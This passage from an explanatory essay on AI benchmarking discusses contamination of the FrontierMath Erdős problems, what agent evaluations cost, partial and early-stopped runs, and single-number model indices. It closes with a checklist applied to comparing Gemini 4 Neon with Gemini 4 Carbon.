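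The 68 conjectures are not entirely independent. Three are alternative answers to one question, so at most one of them can be right. Seven concern the same kind of number set, so a single new idea might solve several. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Future models may see these solutions in training, so Epoch plans to compare them only on problems that were still open at their training cutoff. If all 17 were excluded, 51 problems would remain, and the smallest significant lead would rise to 11.8 points.

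### Cost, secrecy and the demand for one number

The obvious objection to comparing models this way is cost. Even a single run of an agent benchmark can be expensive, and testing several effort levels and harnesses, with repeats of each, multiplies that cost.

| Evaluation | Cost |
|---|---|
| one agent on eight benchmarks (median) | about $800 |
| one pass of SWE-bench Multimodal with an expensive frontier model | over $2,200 |
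| one pass of GAIA, a test of general assistants, with a frontier model | $2,829 |
| 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks | about $40,000 |

The first figure comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the second from *EarlyEval* (2026), and the last two from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Comparing two models on the eight benchmarks with five runs each would cost about $8,000. That may be reasonable for a company about to spend far more on one of the models, but not for a small research group.

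Evaluators can save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks. Huang used the saved results of many agents to calculate how many tasks are needed to reach the same verdict as the full benchmark, allowing at most 5% wrong verdicts of each kind and at most 25% unresolved comparisons. Determining which agent scores higher took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, 25% on tau-bench, and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On the smaller SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough, though fewer tasks were needed when the threshold was a lead of 5 or 10 points. Partial runs can therefore save a lot when only large differences matter, but an evaluator can't know what share of the tasks to run without earlier results. Matching the full benchmark's verdict also doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right, because it may itself be due to chance.

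*EarlyEval* saves money by predicting the outcome of an attempt and stopping it early, and reports that success rates and rankings stay about the same. Stopping early suits routine comparisons but is riskier in a safety evaluation, where a success late in a long attempt may be the most important result.

Private tasks are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check them, so an evaluator should let an independent expert inspect them. Open problems can be made public because they have no solution to leak until someone solves them, but FrontierMath Erdős lost a quarter of its problems this way within two months.

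Developers will always control some of the settings, such as which effort levels and conversation features to offer, and they decide when to publish prices and which result to advertise. They also know best how their models work, so ignoring their advice could make a test less realistic. A reasonable compromise is to accept any setting that every customer can use, as ARC Prize does, and to report a result from a common harness beside it. Independent evaluators can then repeat both. Results from settings that the developer doesn't sell deserve less weight because independent evaluators can't repeat them.

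Most people want one number. Artificial Analysis argues that its Intelligence Index is the most useful single summary available, while acknowledging that it may not suit every use. A single number helps someone narrow down dozens of models, but it depends heavily on which tests it includes. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported that when GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis found it performed similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm then changed the tests in the index, and in version 4.3 the same two models scored 53 (Astra) and 47 (Sol).

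The choice of subject can have a similar effect. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* page listed Astra at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. A headline number is less misleading when the publisher states its version, cost and margin of error, and shows the results for each subject beside it.

### A checklist for readers

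On November 18, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index and cost about 17% less per task. The table applies seven questions to that comparison, using the methodology for version 5.0.1 of the index.

| Question | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|
| Does the test match the decision? | Only for mixed work. Office tasks, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. |
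| Did the models have the same compute? | No, but the model with the higher score also cost less, so extra spending can't explain its lead. |
| Were the harness and grader the same? | Yes in principle, since Artificial Analysis tests all models under standard conditions. Models grade several of the tests. |
| Are there enough tasks? | Five of the nine tests have 100 tasks or fewer, and they make up 55% of the index. |
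| Did the models repeat the tasks? | Three to five times on most of the small tests, but only once on AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15%. |
| Is the gap larger than its likely error? | Probably not. It would have to be about 3.5 points. |
| Can readers compare the models task by task? | Not from the index values, so they can't make a paired comparison. |

The 3.5-point figure is a rough estimate. It assumes evenly spread solve rates, uses Miller's value for the differences between models, and treats every test as pass or fail. These assumptions give the gap a standard error of about 1.8 points. Two models from the same developer probably succeed on many of the same tasks, so the true figure may be lower.

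For someone who already uses Carbon, Neon's lower cost is a better reason to try it than its higher score. They could test both models on a sample of their own work, with the same settings and several attempts at each task, to see whether Neon's results are any worse.
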